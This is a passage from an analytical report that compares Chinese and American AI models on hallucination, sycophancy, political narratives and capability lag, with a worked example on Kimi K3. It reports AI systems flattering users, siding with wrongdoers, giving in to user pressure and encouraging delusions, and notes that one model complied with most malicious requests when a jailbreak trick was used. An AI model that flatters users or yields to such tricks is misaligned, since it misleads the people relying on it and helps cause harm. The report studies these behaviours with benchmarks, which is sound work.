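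This ranking depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer lost half as many points as a right answer gained, the two models would score about the same. If it lost three times as many, as might be appropriate in a hospital, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 48, so American models hold the top three places. The 2026 scores for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro come from the first version of the test. Artificial Analysis has since removed the questions that had become too easy, so those scores aren't comparable with the ones in the table.

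Chinese models differed widely from one another on the first version. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in April that DeepSeek V4 Pro had a net score of −10 and a hallucination rate of 94%. Those figures imply that it got about 43% of the questions right and 53% wrong. A program that declined every question would have scored zero. Kimi K2.6, from the same month, got 33% right but had a net score of 6, because it declined far more of the questions it couldn't answer.

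Its successor, Kimi K3, scored 18 in July. Artificial Analysis (2026) called the rise in its hallucination rate from 39% to 51% a regression. But that rate excludes questions answered correctly, and K3 answered more of them correctly (46%). Its wrong answers rose only from about 26% to 28% of all questions, while refusals and partial answers fell.

K3 was also less than eight months behind the frontier on this test. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, frontier models scored only slightly above zero, and K3 scored higher than that eight months later.

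The rankings of American companies have also changed. At launch, Anthropic led because its models had low hallucination rates, while xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy. A year later, an Anthropic model had the highest accuracy and two Google models had the lowest hallucination rates. The tendency to hallucinate probably depends more on training choices than on anything lasting about a company or its country, since the rankings changed this much in a year.

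In a separate test, HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* also rated DeepSeek's models as relatively weak at avoiding false facts and at sticking to what the user gave them.

Contamination doesn't seem to affect the new version of AA-Omniscience yet. Across 86 models at its launch in October 2026, net scores averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones.

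### Disagreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. A model can be sycophantic about a checkable claim, such as a date, or about the user's conduct and character. Sycophancy can also be subtle, as when a model leaves out an objection. A model that corrects a wrong date may still praise a bad business plan, so tests of sycophancy can rank the same models differently.

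In October 2025, researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon tested how 11 models responded to people seeking personal advice. The Korea Times (2025) reported that the study found leading Chinese and American models "highly sycophantic", and that such flattery may make people less likely to make up after a quarrel. According to Asianet Newsable, the models came from companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Some were already old, including Google's Gemini 1.5.

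*Are you the asshole?* found that Alibaba's Qwen did worst on one test of flattery and best on another. The first test used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and other readers had decided that each of these posters was in the wrong. Qwen sided with the poster 79% of the time and Gemini 18%. The second test used more than 6,000 statements describing actions that could harm the user or someone else. Qwen endorsed 20% of them, DeepSeek's model endorsed about 70%, and the average was 47%. With the Reddit posts alone, Qwen would have looked like evidence that Chinese models flatter users more than American models do.

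DeepSeek's models have also done badly under pressure from a user:

- RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* describes an audit with more than 40,000 questions about popular films and novels. Each model produced true and false statements, judged them, and then answered again after a user nudged it towards an error. Claude resisted best, and ChatGPT and Grok did moderately well. DeepSeek and Google's Gemini both gave in nearly half the time.
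- Spiral-Bench, by the researcher Sam Paech, tests whether a model encourages a user's delusions over 30 simulated conversations. The simulated user is itself a Chinese model, Kimi K2, playing a trusting person who is easily led. In the 2025 results that The Decoder reported, GPT-5 and o3 scored over 86 points for safe behaviour and DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 22.4.

Both results cover only one Chinese developer, so they don't show how other Chinese companies' models behave. BullshitBench covers more developers. Peter Gostev wrote its 100 questions, which use real terms from software, finance, law, medicine and physics but make no sense. A model passes if it clearly rejects the question, and gets no credit for a confident answer. The table shows the best result that Arena lists for each of seven developers, from models released up to early 2026.

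| Developer | Country | Model | Nonsense clearly rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | US | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| xAI | US | Grok 4.20 (multi-agent) | 67% |
| OpenAI | US | GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Google | US | Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| Baidu | China | ERNIE 4.5 | 4% |

The American developers average 64% and the Chinese ones 32%. But the Chinese scores range from 4% to 78%, and nationality accounts for only about 28% of the variation among the seven developers. If we assigned the three "China" labels at random, the two averages would differ by at least this much about one time in four. Most of the variation is therefore between developers from the same country, and the difference between countries could be chance. Model age also matters, since ERNIE 4.5 dates from 2025 and OpenAI's older GPT-4o scored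 only 12%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three judges, all of them American models. Judging its own answers can't alone explain its first place, because even if it had passed all of them, the other two judges would still have given it an average of 86.5%.

The scoring rule is a more serious problem. *BullshitBench v2*, a critique of the benchmark, found that it rewards blunt refusals to engage, so scores depend on a model's style of reply as well as its ability to spot nonsense. A model that notices the problem but politely tries to help anyway gets only partial credit. DeepSeek's 13% may therefore understate how often its model noticed something wrong.

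For several model families, letting the model reason more lowered its score. Arena suggests that training for reasoning teaches models to solve whatever problem they receive. This would fit RLVR, in which nearly every practice question has a right answer and rejecting the question is rarely rewarded. But Anthropic's and Alibaba's scores show that a developer can train a reasoning model to object.

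*Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern across 18 models, including Huawei's Pangu Ultra, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1. The models' core reasoning abilities had converged, while traits such as sycophancy still varied greatly.

### Answering freely on political subjects

In September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American reference models. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that the figure comes from a set of "politically sensitive questions". CAISI compared DeepSeek's V3.1, R1 and R1-0528 with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4.

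TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* adds that CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's service, so filters on DeepSeek's website couldn't have caused the result. The model must have learned the narratives in training.

"Four times as many" doesn't show how common the narratives were, since the ratio would be the same for 2% and 8% as for 20% and 80%. CAISI's December 2025 test of Kimi K2 Thinking is more informative because it gives a "CCP alignment score", the average share of the party's talking points that a model agrees with when asked about them. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and even less in Spanish and Arabic. In Chinese it scored about the same as R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. CAISI had expanded its question set by then, so the percentages can't be compared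 with the September results.

Chinese regulation gives developers a reason to train their models to give the official account of political topics instead of refusing to discuss them. The government's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services open to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines state power or national unity. Technical guidance from 2024 asks a service to refuse at least 95% of a list of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a list of permitted ones. The permitted list has to cover subjects such as China's political system and history, so a model that refuses every political question can't meet both targets.

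The measures don't apply to a foreign company that runs the weights for users abroad, but the model keeps whatever the developer trained into it. The higher score in Chinese may mean that the developer trained mainly for users in China, or it may come from Chinese-language training text, which already reflects state censorship.

CAISI's test can't show whether Chinese models are more politically constrained overall, because it covers only the Chinese government's narratives. The choice of subject was also political. South China Morning Post's *Tech war* notes that President Trump's AI Action Plan had called for tests of how far Chinese models follow state narratives, and that CAISI's report called these models "adversary AI". A balanced test would also include equally sensitive questions about American foreign policy and domestic politics.

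Tests of American models usually measure partisan bias instead. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025), Anthropic gave models matching requests from opposite sides of American politics and checked whether they treated both alike. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Claude's score should be treated with some caution, because Anthropic designed the test and a Claude model graded it. The test included no Chinese models. Its results also can't be compared with CAISI's, because a model could treat both American parties alike and still repeat a narrative they share.

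American models also refuse some requests, but mostly for safety reasons, as with many requests about hacking. R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model, was not cautious in general. According to NIST, in September 2025 it complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI's figures show that a political constraint also differs from weak reasoning. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with almost four times as many talking points in Chinese as in English, although its parameters were the same in both languages. A general weakness outside English is an unlikely explanation, because the model scored 83.2% on MMMLU, a test of general knowledge in many languages, close to Claude Opus 4's 83.8%. R1-0528 was more censored than the original R1, yet it scored 15 points higher on OTIS-AIME and 19 points higher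 on SWE-Bench Verified.

The constraint still matters to anyone whose work involves the affected subjects. An analyst who asks about the risk of a blockade of Taiwan may get a poor answer, whatever the cause. A tester could measure how far the effect extends by pairing each sensitive question with one that requires the same reasoning about another country. If a model did worse only on the sensitive questions, a buyer could use it for tax or engineering work without much concern.

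### Whether the habits go together

DeepSeek's models gave in to users, repeated official narratives and rarely declined questions they couldn't answer, which probably helps explain why many people regard these three habits as a single Chinese weakness. Other developers' results were more mixed across the habits. Google's newest models have the lowest hallucination rates, but Gemini gave in to nudging about as often as DeepSeek. Claude models resisted nudging and rejected nonsense better than any others, while Fable 5.1 guessed wrongly on most of the facts it didn't know. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 rejected more nonsense than any model from OpenAI or Google. These tests used different models on different dates, so they can't establish a proper correlation between the habits, but they give little reason to expect one strong enough to predict one habit from another.

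Of the three, only admitting ignorance has a good claim to be included in a single capability figure. Recognising the limits of one's knowledge is a skill that affects the value of every factual answer. Artificial Analysis includes it in the Intelligence Index, which gives a weight of 10% to AA-Omniscience accuracy and 5% to the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate). A model that cut its hallucination rate from 94% to 11% with no change in accuracy would gain about four index points, which is sizeable next to the 18-point gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 in late November.

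Under that method, however, a model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and collect all five points. Something close to this happened on an earlier version of the test, where Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny Chinese model, as having the lowest hallucination rate of any model, at 1%. The net score avoids this problem because declining every question earns nothing.

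Resistance to flattery is harder to include, because Qwen's results show that the choice of questions can move a model from last place to first. Political constraint should be left out of the capability measure altogether. It varies by subject and language, and including it could make a model look worse at mathematics because of its answers about Taiwan. CAISI already keeps political constraint separate from capability, since the eight-month lag it found for DeepSeek V4 Pro covers only five technical fields. A newspaper choosing a model for its foreign desk would need the political results, broken down by language, far more than an engineering firm would.

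## Worked example: how far behind was Kimi K3?

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, beat every American model on one test and was at least seven months behind on another. Other estimates from the same summer lie between these two, and most of them are based on sound results.

### Moonshot's 35 results

Moonshot published 35 scores for K3 alongside those of its rivals. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Opus 4.8 had been Anthropic's flagship until Fable 5 came out five weeks earlier, so K3's result changes from a clear loss to a large win when it is compared with a slightly older rival.

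Counting wins gives a narrow lead the same weight as a wide one. K3 led by less than one percentage point in five of its 19 wins over Sol and five of its 12 wins over Fable 5. On BrowseComp, which tests how well a model finds information on the web, K3 beat Sol by 91.2% to 90.4%. K3's score relied on software that condenses the model's history when it grows long. Without that software, K3 scored 90.4%, the same as Sol.

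The comparison also depends on the mix of tests. Moonshot listed five tests twice, with and without tools, so the 35 results come from only 30 tests. Twelve of the results are for vision. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on all 12 but beat Fable 5 on only three, so the emphasis on vision helped K3 against Opus 4.8 and hurt it against Fable 5.

scaling01 also listed what Moonshot had left out:

- any serious maths benchmark
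- any test of hacking, biology or chemistry
- any test of pure reasoning
- any test of how well the model handles very long inputs
- any measure of how much text the model needs to reach an answer

Moonshot said in its announcement that K3 trailed Fable 5 and Sol overall and that users would notice the difference. It also warned that K3 might make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when a request was unclear, a weakness in judging when to ask for clarification.

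### First in a vote, third on an index

K3's best result was in Arena's front-end vote, where it led Fable 5 by 48 points and Sol by 61, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. It came first in six of the seven categories and second in games. The Indian Express reported that voters preferred K3's work about 76% of the time, but that is an average over many opponents. The rate against Fable 5 alone is closer to 57%.

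K3 also led on the legal test Harvey LAB-AA, whose strict pass mark magnifies small differences. According to thezvi's *On Kimi K3*, K3 had a wide lead in completed assignments but met only slightly more of the individual requirements than the runner-up (94.6% versus 93.6%).

On the Intelligence Index, K3 scored 57, behind Fable 5 with 60 and Sol with 59. scaling01 estimated the lag in months by comparing K3's release date with those of American models that scored on either side of it. Opus 4.8, which scored just below K3, came out 49 days before it, and Fable 5, which scored higher, came out 37 days before it, so the lag was between 1.2 and 1.6 months. K3's score was about a third of the way from Opus 4.8's to Fable 5's, so the central estimate is 1.5 months.

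scaling01 also fitted a curve to each country's best scores over time. The curves were 2.9 months apart, and extending them put Chinese models ahead in late 2027. That forecast looks less likely since Kimi K3.1 Pro fell well behind on the revised index in October.

K3's cost advantage also depended on the test. On the index, Artificial Analysis measured an average cost per task of $0.94 for K3, $1.04 for Sol and $1.80 for Opus 4.8. But on the long office projects of AA-Briefcase, K3 cost more than Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task.

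### The same model on Epoch AI's scale

scaling01 preferred the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) as a measure of general ability, but K3 had no ECI score in its first days. The first estimate came from K3's Intelligence Index score. That index stops at 100 and ECI has no ceiling, so scaling01 fitted a formula of this form:

ECI = a + b × ln(s / (100 − s))

Here s is a model's Intelligence Index score, and a and b are constants fitted to models that have both scores. The logarithm stretches the scale near 0 and 100, where a point is harder to gain. Using it cut the average error by 37% compared with a straight line. The formula gave K3 an ECI of 158.3, with an 80% interval from 154.5 to 162.0.

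Epoch AI then posted some early results for K3. scaling01 combined them with some of Moonshot's and directly calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.5. The estimate probably fell because the new data included FrontierMath, where K3 did badly.

Epoch AI has since published its own score for K3, 157.33 (90% interval 154.74 to 159.70), based on data from 1 September. The table lists the American models that set a record on the scale in the eight months before K3, with the lag counted from each.

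| American model | Released | ECI | Time before K3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.06 | 7.9 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.07 | 7.1 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.22 | 5.3 months |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.55 | 4.4 months |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.71 | 2.8 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.48 | 1.2 months |

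K3 falls between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, so it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Linear interpolation between those two models gives a lag of 4.9 months. The lag would be 7.1 to 7.9 months at the low end of K3's interval and 2.8 to 4.4 months at the high end.

scaling01 had reached the same range of 4.4 to 5.3 months with the preliminary score, although the published one is almost two points higher. The other models' scores had moved as well. Fable 5's rose from 160 to 162.48, so K3's deficit to it actually grew slightly, from 4.5 points to 5.2. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, a deficit of that size means that Fable 5 could handle tasks about twice as long.

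The lag is about five months on ECI but a month and a half on the Intelligence Index, mainly because the two scales rate older OpenAI models differently. ECI puts GPT-5.4 Pro, from March, above both K3 and Opus 4.8, whereas on the Intelligence Index no American model had passed K3's level before June. Both scales place K3 close to Opus 4.8, slightly ahead of it on the Intelligence Index and slightly behind it on ECI (157.33 to 157.73).

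Part of this comes from OpenAI's Pro models, which use more computing power per question. Without them, the first American model to score above K3 on ECI would be the ordinary GPT-5.5, and the lag would be 2.8 months. A buyer who would never pay for a Pro model might reasonably use that figure.

Trend lines give slightly longer lags. Epoch AI's line through the record-setting models reached K3's score around 10 February, 5.1 months before K3 came out. scaling01 used the preliminary score, drew one line for each country, and found the lines 6.1 months apart.

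By any of these ECI estimates, K3 was a good but not exceptional Chinese release. Its lag was shorter than Epoch AI's seven-month average for Chinese models, as is normal on a release day, but longer than the four-month minimum. thezvi pointed out that K3's preliminary score lay exactly on the trend line for Chinese models.

### Eleven months, or less than eight

For the forward-looking lag, scaling01 asked when a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April and made available only to selected partners. The model had no official ECI, so scaling01 estimated one of 161 by converting a score from Anthropic's own version of the index. The trend line for Chinese models reaches 161 on 7 March 2027.

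That is 11 months after the release of Mythos Preview, the starting point scaling01 used. Someone asking in July how much longer China would need should count from July, which gives a little under eight months. Anthropic's staff had been using a version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, and counting from then gives more than 12 months.

The forecast is also uncertain. Even if the estimate of 161 is right, the 90% band around the Chinese trend runs from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. Moonshot's trend line, which is steeper than the national one, reaches 161 on 23 December 2026. In early December, both that date and the national trend's central date were still in the future.

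### Research maths and hacking

K3 did much worse on FrontierMath than you would expect from its overall score, solving only about 39% of Tier 4. scaling01 noted that K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro on the benchmark. GPT-5.2 Pro came out 7.1 months before K3, so the lag on research maths was at least that long.

Moonshot's service was overloaded in the first days, but server errors are unlikely to explain the result. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a bad case from 2025, when server errors affected eight of 48 problems for xAI's Grok 4. That is far fewer than the roughly 20 problems that separate K3 from Fable 5.

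UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of K3's hacking ability on 23 July. They called it preliminary because it used a small set of public and private tests. K3 scored 32% on the public benchmark ExploitBench, which was higher than GLM-5.2's 24% but less than half the leading American models' average. In a simulated attack of 32 steps, K3 completed 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models.

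The two institutes did not state the lag in months. The Decoder judged the results consistent with the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI had found for earlier open-weight models. CAISI's separate July tests, in which GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% on ExploitBench, allow a rough check. If the two setups were similar, K3 was at least 2.8 months behind on this benchmark.

### The verdicts of July

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* gave the boldest verdict, relying mainly on Arena's votes. K3 led the front-end vote, and in the broader text ranking it had tied with Sol and passed the standard version of Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI". Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s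 Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes his view that K3 had overturned the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap. Shen's *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) reported that analysts were now talking about "weeks".

Other commentators thought K3 was good but still months behind. thezvi estimated a lag of at least four months, with a best guess of six. Dean Ball of OpenAI found K3 about level with the best public models of early 2026 at agentic coding, which implies a lag of three and a half to six and a half months. Ryan Greenblatt estimated about eight months, but he was mainly judging the quality of K3's first stage of training. thezvi also thought K3 was further behind in that stage than in later training.

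Clark, in *Import AI 465*, praised K3's scores but suspected that Moonshot had tuned the model to benchmarks at some cost to its general ability. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so both Clark and Ball work for Moonshot's competitors.)

Later results mostly support the middle estimates. Epoch AI's published score implies a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, which fits thezvi's minimum and Ball's impression. The evidence for Clark's suspicion is mixed. K3 came second on AA-Briefcase, a private test that Moonshot couldn't have practised on directly, but it fell far behind Fable 5 on Surge AI's long finance assignments.

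The claim that China had caught up was true of front-end design but not in general. Even the lag of weeks on the Intelligence Index was soon out of date. Eight days after K3's release, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which scored 161.59 on ECI. The best Chinese model released between K3 and mid-August, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, scored 156.42, slightly below K3.

| Measurement | Result for K3 | Why it differs |
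| --- | --- | --- |
| Arena's front-end vote | Ahead of every American model | Covers one kind of work, judged by users' preferences |
| Moonshot's 35 results | Ahead of Opus 4.8 on 30, Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12 | Moonshot chose the tests and left out research maths and hacking |
| Intelligence Index, nearest models | 1.2 to 1.6 months behind | Gives much weight to agent tasks and puts older OpenAI models below K3 |
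| Intelligence Index, trend lines | 2.9 months behind | Smooths out the cluster of releases just before K3 |
| ECI without OpenAI's Pro models | 2.8 months behind, counted from GPT-5.5 | Leaves out models that use more computing power per question |
| ECI, nearest models | 4.4 to 5.3 months behind | Covers more benchmarks, including FrontierMath, and counts the Pro models |
| ECI, trend lines | 5.1 to 6.1 months behind | Depends on which models and scores go into the lines |
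| Joint hacking assessment | Far below the leading American models, with no official lag | Preliminary, with few tests in a field that Moonshot's table omitted |
| FrontierMath | At least 7.1 months behind | Tests research maths, one of K3's weakest subjects |
| Forecast for matching Mythos Preview | 11 months from that model's release, or under 8 from K3's | Looks forward, and to a stronger model that few people could use |
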